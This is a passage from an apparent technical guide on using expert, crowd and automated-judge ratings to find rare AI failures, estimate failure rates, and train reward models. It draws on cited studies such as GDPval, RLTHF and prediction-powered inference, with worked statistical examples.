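| User complaints | Faults that users notice | Errors that users believe, and harm that appears much later |
| High-stakes topics | Failures in areas known to be dangerous | Danger in a question that looks harmless |
| Prompts that experts write to make the model fail | Weaknesses in unusual situations, before any user meets them | Situations the experts don't imagine |
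| Disagreement between raters or models | Difficult cases and unclear rules | Errors that all of them make |

Of these, only a random sample directly gives the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

Users who get a friendly answer saying they can take simvastatin with clarithromycin have no reason to complain at first, but a topic screen for pairs of drug names would catch the question. The screen would miss it if the user wrote "my cholesterol tablet" and "the antibiotic they gave me", as many patients do. A pharmacist trying to make the model fail can test this kind of wording, along with brand names, misspellings and a statin that the user mentioned six messages earlier.

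Before a release, there are no complaints to review, so it makes sense to start with high-stakes topics and expert-written prompts. After the release, experts should read serious complaints even if there are few, because each may reveal a kind of failure the developer can then screen for.

### Sending experts the cases on which models disagree

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement to decide where two education experts should spend their time. The experts had spent six months writing a codebook, a set of instructions for labelling what tutors do in maths lessons. It had 29 labels, plus "none" for anything else.

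He and colleagues went back to the earliest version of the codebook and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 things that tutors had said. They measured disagreement on each one with

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six choose different labels. A three-three split scores 0.39 and a five-one split scores 0.25.

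They then picked 120 cases with disagreement, ten for each of 12 labels, favouring cases that brought in a label the models hadn't yet confused with the one in question. The experts labelled 60 cases each and gave reasons, without seeing the models' choices. This took about 2.8 hours per expert. Another model used their labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook, and the original six models applied each version to 4,032 new cases:

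| Codebook | Agreement with the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by AI from the disagreements alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by AI, then partly edited by the experts | 52.0–53.7% |
| Rewritten from the experts' answers to questions about the disagreements | 55.2–60.5% |
| Rewritten from the experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

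Knowing where the models disagreed was useful only after an expert determined which model was right. Asking experts to edit AI suggestions was a poor use of their time, though it took each expert less than an hour.

The 2.8-hour figure is a little misleading because it leaves out the six months the experts had already spent learning to make these distinctions. The study also didn't compare these results with having the experts label 120 random cases, so some of the gain may come from asking for reasons rather than from choosing difficult cases. There is separate evidence that disagreement between models marks difficult cases. On 825 cases that the experts had labelled earlier, the majority vote of three models was less accurate when the models disagreed more.

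A developer looking for dangerous answers should be wary of ranking cases by D. If five models label an answer safe and one labels it dangerous, D is only 0.25, but that one model may be the only one to account for the interaction. It makes more sense to send an expert every case in which at least one model labels the answer dangerous.

Disagreement between models can also reveal errors that a model makes confidently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) scored one model's answers using a second model, giving higher scores to answers whose words the second model rated less probable. On a test of general knowledge, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores based on the first model's own uncertainty did so 59% of the time. All the models were small, so the figures may differ for current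 ones.

### Errors that models share

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. If two models wrongly accept shares a and b of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims, and reviewing the claims they disagree on would find 90% of the better model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and the same review would find only about half of those mistakes.

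Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found correlations of about this size. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. A second model's classifier gave a different answer on only about two-fifths of the better classifier's mistakes. The models' own yes-or-no answers shared even more errors. On one dataset, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

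Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, made almost no difference. Their errors were less correlated, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 8.4% or 9.8%, depending on the type of classifier, for models from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on realistic data instead of assuming that models from different developers make different mistakes.

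Automated judges also share errors in professional subjects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that one automated judge made on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is strong evidence against trusting a majority vote, but weaker evidence against using disagreement between models to choose what experts review. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so at least one must have disagreed with the majority on about 90% of the questions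 the majority got wrong. A developer that sends experts every question on which the models disagree would catch most of those errors, but might also send them many correct answers.

Choosing outputs that human raters disagree about has a different drawback, because an expert can't settle every disagreement. An expert can help when the raters disagree because they don't know the answer, but not when they disagree because the question has no single right answer.

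In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tried to separate these cases using 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Requesting human labels where an automated judge's uncertainty seemed to come from ignorance removed 83% more error than requesting them where total uncertainty was highest. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well. The judge's stated confidence was no guide, because it averaged above 90 out of 100 even though the judge's predictions were poor. A developer can therefore start by sending experts the kinds of output they have reviewed least.

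### Routing comparisons to people or AI

Developers face a similar choice when they collect preference data, since they can have AI label most comparisons and pay people to label the rest. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues, who released MultiPref, built a system that decides which comparisons go to people and which go to AI. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that the system predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then chooses a mixture predicted to do well. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models, including by having them pick the best of several answers, but left open whether the gains would carry over to training a language model.

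In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) went on to train language models and included the comparison with random selection that He's study lacks. They had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on those labels. They kept a label when the reward model gave the answer GPT-4o preferred a much higher score, and automatically reversed it when the reward model strongly favoured the other answer. People labelled comparisons from the uncertain range in between, and the process then started again with a new reward model.

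On a public set of preferences between chatbot answers, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with people labelling only 6% of the comparisons. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen comparisons barely helped. A language model trained on the improved labels beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% for random selection and 55.7% when people had labelled everything.

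Besides finding the right comparisons for people to label, Xu and colleagues counted each human label four times and left the most doubtful AI labels out of training. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the remaining wrong labels outweighed the corrections.

For expert review, the main worry is the comparisons that nobody checks. If GPT-4o prefers the friendly answer that says yes about clarithromycin, and the reward model learns the same preference, the score gap will be large and the label will stay unchanged. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data. They also measured accuracy against ordinary human preferences, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

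Later work examines what kind of label to buy and how many. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing a budget between correct answers and judgments of which AI answer is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons barely improved a reward model, while adding checked and filtered comparisons kept improving it. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the checked comparisons, and software handled the rest.

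Ding and colleagues compared several selection rules directly. Their most successful one estimates the error in a cheap model's label by asking stronger models. If q is the cheap model's probability that a person prefers answer A, and m is the average probability from the stronger models, then

estimated error = m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q²

If the cheap model gives A a 90% probability and the stronger models give it 20% on average, the estimated error is 0.65. If every model gives A 50%, the estimated error is 0.25. The rule therefore sends people the case where the cheap model is confident and the stronger models disagree with it before the case where every model is uncertain.

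They tested it on simulated users' preferences, with a budget to replace a fifth of the AI labels with true ones. On one collection, label quality started at 81.9 out of 100. Replacing labels at random raised it to 85.5, replacing those the cheap model was least certain about to 86.8, replacing those the stronger models disagreed on most to 87.4, and replacing those with the highest estimated error to 90.4. Perfect selection would have reached 96.8. The estimate still fails when the stronger models make the same mistake as the cheap model.

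### OpenAI's review of sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a real review of rare failures. The company had updated GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress. It wrote detailed guides to the relevant conversations and to good and bad responses, checked them with outside experts, and estimated how common the conversations were:

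| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures measure how often the situations arise, and bad responses to them are rarer still. A psychiatrist reading random messages would have to read about 10,000 to find one with signs of psychosis or mania. The clinicians judged 677 responses in the mental health category, and they would have had to read about 6.8 million messages to find that many at random.

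The estimates depend on an automated screen, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to detect a useful share of such conversations. It also says that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

OpenAI built test sets from conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on mental health, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. The reviewers agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

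The reductions are relative, so a 39% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 30.5% or from 2% to 1.22%. The reductions are good evidence that the new model handles these difficult conversations better, but they don't measure how often either model fails an ordinary user.

OpenAI's automated scores are even easier to misread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 passed 27.3% of the mental health test and the October version passed 92.6%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the August score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three-quarters of such conversations that month.

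A model's pass rate on a test depends on how the developer chose the conversations. Suppose a model handles 98% of 100,000 sensitive conversations well. The developer can combine 730 of its 2,000 failures with 270 successes to make a test with a 27% pass rate. The developer could make a test with the same pass rate if the model handled only 80% of the conversations well.

Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the new model's improvement. If two models are equally good but fail in different conversations, the new one will score much higher on a test made from the old one's failures. This may explain some of the rise from 27.3% to 92.6%. A fairer comparison would use difficult conversations chosen without seeing either model's responses.

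OpenAI estimated that, in live traffic, responses falling short of its guidelines had dropped by 65% for mental health, by 65% for self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These estimates used the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline, while the clinicians compared against GPT-4o, so one set of figures can't be used to confirm the other.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult mental health test but seemed slightly better in a trial with real users. OpenAI had little confidence in the trial result because bad responses were so rare and the trial was fairly small. Both results could also be right, since the test consists mostly of very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and few users have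 conversations like that.

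## Combining expert judgments with crowd and automated ratings

Even a developer that chooses well what experts review ends up with a few expensive expert verdicts and many cheap ratings from crowd raters or automated judges. If it counts them all equally, the cheap ratings outweigh the expert verdicts, but ignoring the cheap ratings wastes information. The right way to combine them depends on whether the developer wants to judge one output, estimate the whole model's failure rate, or produce data to train the next model.

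### Weighing votes on one output

Suppose a pharmacist flags an answer as dangerous and several crowd raters say it is fine. If raters make their mistakes independently, and safe and dangerous answers are equally common, each vote should have the weight

ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is the rater's accuracy. The developer adds up the weights on each side and accepts the heavier side. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes under those assumptions.

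A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who flips a coin gets 0. If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the crowd raters 60%, it takes six crowd votes, with a total weight of 2.43, to outweigh the pharmacist, because five add up to only 2.03.

The starting count is easy to adjust when safe and dangerous answers aren't equally common. If only 1% of answers are dangerous, the count starts at ln(0.01 / 0.99), or −4.60. One pharmacist's flag raises it to −2.40, which means an 8% chance that the answer is dangerous, and a second pharmacist's flag raises the chance to 45%. An 8% chance that an answer could kill someone is a good reason to hold it back and ask a second pharmacist, even though the count is still below zero.

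Accuracy also depends on the question. Crowd raters who are right 60% of the time overall might be right 85% of the time about clarity and 35% of the time about drug interactions. At 35% the weight is −0.62, so their approval would count against the answer. In practice it is safer to leave out their votes on drug interactions, because few developers will have measured the 35% well enough to rely on it.

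Agreement between weak raters is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible labels, because two people who are guessing are less likely to pick the same wrong one. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives each rater a weight of ln(am / (1 − a)), where a is the rater's accuracy and m is the number of wrong labels. With five labels, a crowd rater with 60% accuracy has a weight of 1.79 and an expert with 90% accuracy has a weight of 3.58, so two crowd votes equal one expert vote. The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels, but often one wrong label is much more tempting than the rest.

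### Finding out how accurate each rater is

If raters have judged test answers with known faults, the developer can estimate their accuracy from their scores. A short test can produce infinite weights, because someone who gets all 20 answers right has an estimated accuracy of 100%. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight a − 1/2, which never goes above 0.5, but they warn that it can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert. Another fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to everyone's record, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22 and gives a weight of 3.04.

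A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can also estimate raters' accuracy without any known answers. *AGORA* (2026) describes it compactly. Each output has an unobserved true class, such as "safe" or "dangerous", and each rater has a table of how often they give each label to outputs of each class. The method looks for the classes and tables that make the actual votes most likely. It usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and calculating each rater's table from it. It then uses the tables to reweight the votes, which changes some of the verdicts, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

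The table is more useful than a single accuracy figure. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a rater who approves everything is 99% accurate and would get a weight of 4.60 based on accuracy alone, more than twice the pharmacist's. The table shows that this rater says "safe" just as often when the answer is dangerous as when it is safe, so the vote contains no information and gets a weight of zero.

The method fails in the situation that makes expert review necessary. Suppose five crowd raters and a pharmacist judge 100 answers, ten of which recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. The crowd raters have never heard of the interaction and approve all 100, while the pharmacist flags the ten. Because the method starts from the majority vote, it labels all 100 answers safe and estimates that the crowd raters are perfect and the pharmacist is wrong 10% of the time. The votes fit equally well with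 a perfect pharmacist and crowd raters who are wrong 10% of the time, so the developer has to bring in outside knowledge, either by fixing the true labels of some answers or by setting the pharmacist's accuracy from a separate test.

Automated judges show how much shared errors can cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth with

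effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes didn't help much. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method lowered this to 70.7%, though it did slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset. Even weighting the votes by each judge's measured accuracy gained only 0.2 points.

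Kohli's answer key was the majority vote of 100 crowd annotators, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on sentences where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the six crowd raters who outvoted the pharmacist. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, they would count as about two independent votes, with a combined weight of 0.82 against the pharmacist's 2.20. At any correlation above about 0.18, even a thousand such raters would not outweigh one pharmacist. Developers should therefore measure how often crowd raters make the same mistake on the same test answer before letting a crowd overrule an expert.

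### Estimating a failure rate from cheap and expert ratings

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about how often it fails than about any single output. Cheap ratings of many outputs can estimate that failure rate precisely, but the estimate may be badly wrong. Expert ratings avoid this bias, but the estimate is imprecise because they cover only a few outputs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines the two by using a small set of trusted labels to measure the error in a large set of cheap ones.

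In an invented example, cheap raters judge 10,000 outputs and fail 6% of them. Experts judge a random 400 of the same outputs without seeing the cheap ratings:

| | Experts fail it | Experts pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap raters fail it | 18 | 4 |
| Cheap raters pass it | 26 | 352 |

On these 400, the experts fail 44 outputs, or 11%, and the cheap raters fail 22, or 5.5%. The cheap raters therefore miss a net 5.5% of outputs, and the developer adds this to their overall figure:

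corrected rate = 6% + (11% − 5.5%) = 11.5%

The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays because of luck in sampling, is

√(variance of the expert-minus-cheap differences / 400 + variance of the cheap ratings / 10,000)

Here the standard error is √(0.0720 / 400 + 0.0564 / 10,000), or 1.4 percentage points. The experts' ratings alone would give a failure rate of 11% with a standard error of 1.6 points. The correction has removed the cheap raters' bias, which would have led the developer to report about half the real failure rate. But adding 10,000 cheap ratings to the 400 expert ratings has reduced the standard error by only 0.2 points.

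To reach the same precision with experts alone, the developer would need about 128 more reviews, which would cost $1,600 at $12.50 each. Buying 10,000 crowd ratings at $2 each would cost $20,000. The method therefore makes sense when the cheap ratings already exist, or when they come from an automated judge that costs almost nothing.

Cheap ratings can even make the estimate worse. If the cheap raters had failed the same number of outputs at random, the standard error would have been about 1.95 points, and the developer would have done better to ignore them. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out this weakness and improves on the original method. The newer version adjusts how much the cheap ratings contribute, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Useless ratings would get almost no weight, while the cheap ratings in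 the original example would get about 72% of full weight, giving a rate of 11.4% and a standard error of 1.3 points.

### How many expert reviews the cheap ratings save

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a planning rule. If a study would need n expert reviews without any cheap ratings, then with cheap ratings it needs at least

n × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the expert ratings and what the cheap ratings predict they will be. No quantity of cheap ratings can get below this. For a study that would otherwise need 400 expert reviews, the minimum is:

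| Correlation with experts | Expert reviews still needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 384 |
| 0.4 | 336 |
| 0.6 | 256 |
| 0.8 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 76 |

The correlation in the worked example is 0.55, so the developer could cut its expert reviews by at most 30%. With 10,000 cheap ratings, it would need about 284 expert reviews instead of 400.

The bottom rows of the table are probably out of reach for a developer's newest model. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if an automated judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, which is the saving expected from a correlation of about 0.71. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. The strongest available judge is often the model under review or an earlier version of it, so a developer should plan on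 still needing more than half of its expert reviews.

Kim also considers dividing expert reviews unevenly among outputs. Kim cites Kumar and colleagues' study of emotional support, in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on what they were rating. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate strongly with experts' ratings on half of 1,000 outputs (ρ² = 0.8) and weakly on the other half (ρ² = 0.3). The plan that matches the precision of 200 expert reviews with the fewest expert reviews sends experts 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second. The gain over sampling both halves equally is modest. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, in a case where the judge was excellent on one part and almost useless on the other.

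The correction also has to account for how the developer chose the outputs for expert review. If experts review a random 20% of flagged outputs and 1% of unflagged ones, each review of a flagged output counts five times and each review of an unflagged one counts 100 times. Kim's estimate remains valid even when the judge is poor, because the developer sets these percentages itself.

None of this helps much with very rare failures. A random sample of 400 outputs will probably contain none, and a corrected rate of zero would then look misleadingly precise. The correction is best used only for faults that affect at least a few percent of outputs.

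### Automated judges checked against experts

The savings depend on how closely the cheap ratings track the experts', so it matters how well automated judges assess professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks included drafting a legal memo and preparing a sales forecast. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation compared AI work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

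Three experts judged each of a model's three attempts at each task, making 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took an hour at $150 an hour, testing each model would cost almost $300,000, which explains why OpenAI also built an automated judge.

The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 65.7% of the time. A tie on one side and a win on the other counted as half an agreement. A coin flip would score 50% on this measure, so the judge achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. That is a good result for a much cheaper method, but the judge, based on GPT-5, agreed least with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers. Agreement was highest on weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's.

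This pattern is awkward for developers, who most need the judge to grade their own best models. The figures also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, for example when they needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and don't consider the judge a full substitute.

Experts can improve an automated judge by telling it what to look for. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built financial models in spreadsheets, for instance to value a company or plan a takeover. People took an average of more than 18 hours to build such a model and more than two and a half hours to grade one. On ten tasks, the correlation between the automated judge's scores and the human graders' scores was 0.204 when the judge had only a general scoring guide, and 0.627 when it also had a detailed rubric written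 by a finance professional.

By Kim's formula, the judge without the rubric would save at most 4% of expert reviews, and the judge with it up to 39%. Savings that large may cover the cost of the rubric even if it has no other use. But someone without financial expertise wrote the general guide, and the judge with the rubric also worked through one category at a time, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than financial knowledge.

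Even with the rubric, the judge scored AI work too high. Its scores averaged 87.5% for GPT-5.4 and 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 over all 25 tasks, while the human graders' scores averaged 70.9% and 61.8% on the ten tasks they graded. The two sets of tasks differ, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same tendency when they compare the judge with the human graders directly. The human graders thought six of Opus's ten spreadsheets would be quicker to redo than to fix. A developer with a pass mark of 80% would have approved both models if it had relied on the judge's scores instead of the human ones.

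The graders also had different levels of expertise. A finance expert graded the spreadsheets made by people, while trained financial data annotators graded the AI ones and a finance analyst checked their scores. The annotators had finance degrees and two to three years' experience with financial data, but they mostly built templates rather than complete models. Their scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's, so the difference in graders probably didn't change the results much.

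Older studies found a larger gap between LLM judges and experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare answers to 25 questions in each field. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, which may be a difference of only one question out of 25.

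The GPT-4 judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time, an early sign that automated judges tend to agree more with lay users than with experts. Its explanations suggest that this was because it treated longer answers as clearer and missed some harmful advice that the experts immediately flagged. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but developers can still use the method of comparing reasons as well as verdicts.

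### Keeping a judge honest

RAND, a policy research organisation, tested whether a more elaborate judge would close the remaining gap. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), by Dev, Paskov and colleagues, compared five ways of instructing a judge on four expert-graded benchmarks, using five models. Giving the judge a single rubric worked best, reducing its scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse, and having software write or tune the instructions often added noise.

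This suggests starting with the simple version and adding complexity only if it improves agreement with experts on new outputs. Scoring one criterion at a time can still work, since PRBench's judge did so and agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

In several cases, RAND's single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend replacing or supplementing non-expert graders with automated judges when scoring against a rubric. If this finding holds for a developer's own product, it makes sense for experts to write and check the rubric, the judge to apply it, and crowd raters to say whether they understood the answer.

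The developer then needs to know how its judge is wrong. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes fitting a statistical model that predicts each score from who gave it, which model wrote the output, how long the output is, and combinations of these. This approach separates general leniency, favouritism towards particular models or longer answers, and random noise. The paper's examples use simulated data.

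A simple adjustment can fix a judge's leniency but not its favouritism. Suppose experts give model A 6 out of 10 and model B 6.5. A judge that adds two points to every score gives them 8 and 8.5, and the developer can subtract the two points. If the judge also adds another point for models related to it, including A, the scores become 9 and 8.5, and the worse model ranks higher. Subtracting the average error from both scores leaves A ahead. The developer needs expert ratings of both models to measure the judge's error on each.

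Some methods estimate when a judge can be trusted. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate predictor for each judge, task and criterion to estimate whether the judge's score will be close to an expert's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons between chatbots. GPT-5.2's verdicts matched people's on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons, so the method uses them only where a classifier predicts a match. Both approaches need enough trusted labels for training, and a predictor trained on common questions may be wrong about rare ones.

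A judge's calibration can also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether trained judges remain valid for newer models and new questions. In GDPval, the judge's agreement with experts depended on whose work it was grading, which is already a reason for concern. Developers should have experts grade a fresh random sample of each new model's outputs and use it to correct the judge's scores, instead of citing the agreement measured on the previous model.

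### Using expert labels in training

Combining ratings for training is harder, because nobody sees a single corrected number. The simplest approach is to train a reward model on one dataset of expert and crowd comparisons. Suppose 95,000 crowd comparisons favour an appealing but dangerous kind of answer 73% of the time, and 5,000 expert comparisons favour it 5% of the time. The dangerous kind then wins 69.6% of all comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expert comparisons reduce its reward advantage only from about 1 to 0.83, so training will still push the language model towards it.

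Each expert comparison would have to count almost ten times to cancel the advantage completely. Extra weight can help (Xu and colleagues counted each human correction four times), but it also multiplies the experts' mistakes and habits. If three pharmacists supplied all 5,000 comparisons and one of them dislikes bullet points, the model will learn to avoid bullet points.

It is usually better to concentrate the expert labels. A reward model can learn different preferences for different subjects, so the balance of labels within a subject matters most. If only 500 of the crowd's comparisons concern drug interactions and all 5,000 of the experts' do, the dangerous answer wins 11% of the comparisons on that subject. The developer can also remove those 500 crowd comparisons, since they are not good evidence about drugs. The model may still apply general tastes learned from the other 94,500 to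 drug questions, such as the bias against hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

Another option is to train two reward models, one on expert judgments of correctness and safety and one on crowd judgments of clarity and tone. If the developer adds their scores, an answer that the expert model scores 3 points lower still wins when the crowd model scores it 4 points higher, and training will favor answers like that. OpenAI met a version of this problem when it trained GPT-4o with an added reward based on users' clicks, as a later section describes. The developer can instead require a minimum score from the expert model and use the crowd model only to choose among answers that reach it, so that a high crowd score can't make up for an expert score below the minimum. But the expert model's scores are estimates based on limited data, so training may still produce dangerous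 answers that the expert model wrongly approves.

Finally, the developer can skip comparisons and turn experts' criteria into rewards by having an automated judge check each answer against a rubric during training. A judge that gives every answer to a question two extra points does no harm in training, because only the differences between answers affect what the model learns. But a judge that gives higher scores to long answers, or to answers in its own style, is worse in training than in testing, because it changes the model instead of only distorting one score.

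It is hard to say how much expert labels improve a model. Szymanski and colleagues, like Jha, suspect that automated judges side with lay users because they were trained on crowd-made data, but neither tested this. OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of its physicians' work from that of other improvements, and Xu and colleagues tested labels of ordinary preferences.

A developer could measure the effect directly by training three copies of the same model on the same questions. At $12.50 per expert judgment and $2 per crowd judgment, $62,500 buys either 5,000 expert comparisons or 31,250 crowd comparisons. The first copy would get the expert comparisons, the second would get crowd comparisons of the same 5,000 pairs, and the third would get all 31,250 crowd comparisons. Experts who hadn't supplied any of the labels would then judge the three models' answers without knowing which model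 wrote each one. Comparing the first two copies would show what expertise adds, and comparing the first and third would show whether the money is better spent on experts or on more crowd judgments. A much cheaper trial could train only reward models, using the crowd and expert verdicts in MultiPref.

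## What to do when experts disagree

Experts who review AI outputs often disagree. The clinicians in OpenAI's review of sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, and GDPval's professionals did so 71% of the time. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), agreement between physicians ranged from 67% to 95% depending on the task.

A developer can average the scores or count the votes, but neither shows why the experts disagreed. One expert may have misread the answer. They may also have imagined different patients, understood the criterion differently, or wanted different things from a chatbot. Each cause needs its own remedy. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite accounts of how much it matters who the expert is.

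### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three US-trained psychiatrists score 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which of four models had written each answer. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

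The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for "boundaries", which covers how clearly the model explains its limits and whether it recommends professional help. Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor.

Some of these low figures exaggerate the disagreement. The intraclass correlation comes out low when the answers themselves differ little, and on the harm factors the psychiatrists thought most answers fairly safe. On boundaries, though, they were far apart. These are some of their average scores:

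| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of harm (5 = no foreseeable harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| All eight factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The largest gap is 1.69 points, between A and C on boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while A never went below 3. In interviews, C said an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

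Jafari and colleagues trace such gaps to different clinical philosophies. Expert A looked first for anything harmful, B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and C wanted attention to the user's culture and circumstances. The paper describes C as seeing the most harm, but its scoring guide gives harmless answers a 5, so C actually saw the least. A developer that raised all of C's scores to correct for strictness would make the harm scores less accurate.

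The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points both for answers about suicidal thoughts and for answers about hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers were about suicide or self-harm.

Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve this disagreement. That seems too pessimistic about boundaries, where the scoring guide was faulty. A score of 2 meant the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. An answer with no disclaimer that sensibly sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. A and C may have noticed the same things but applied different halves of the guide. Splitting the factor in two would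 probably have resolved most of the differences in scores, but not whether a disclaimer should be compulsory.
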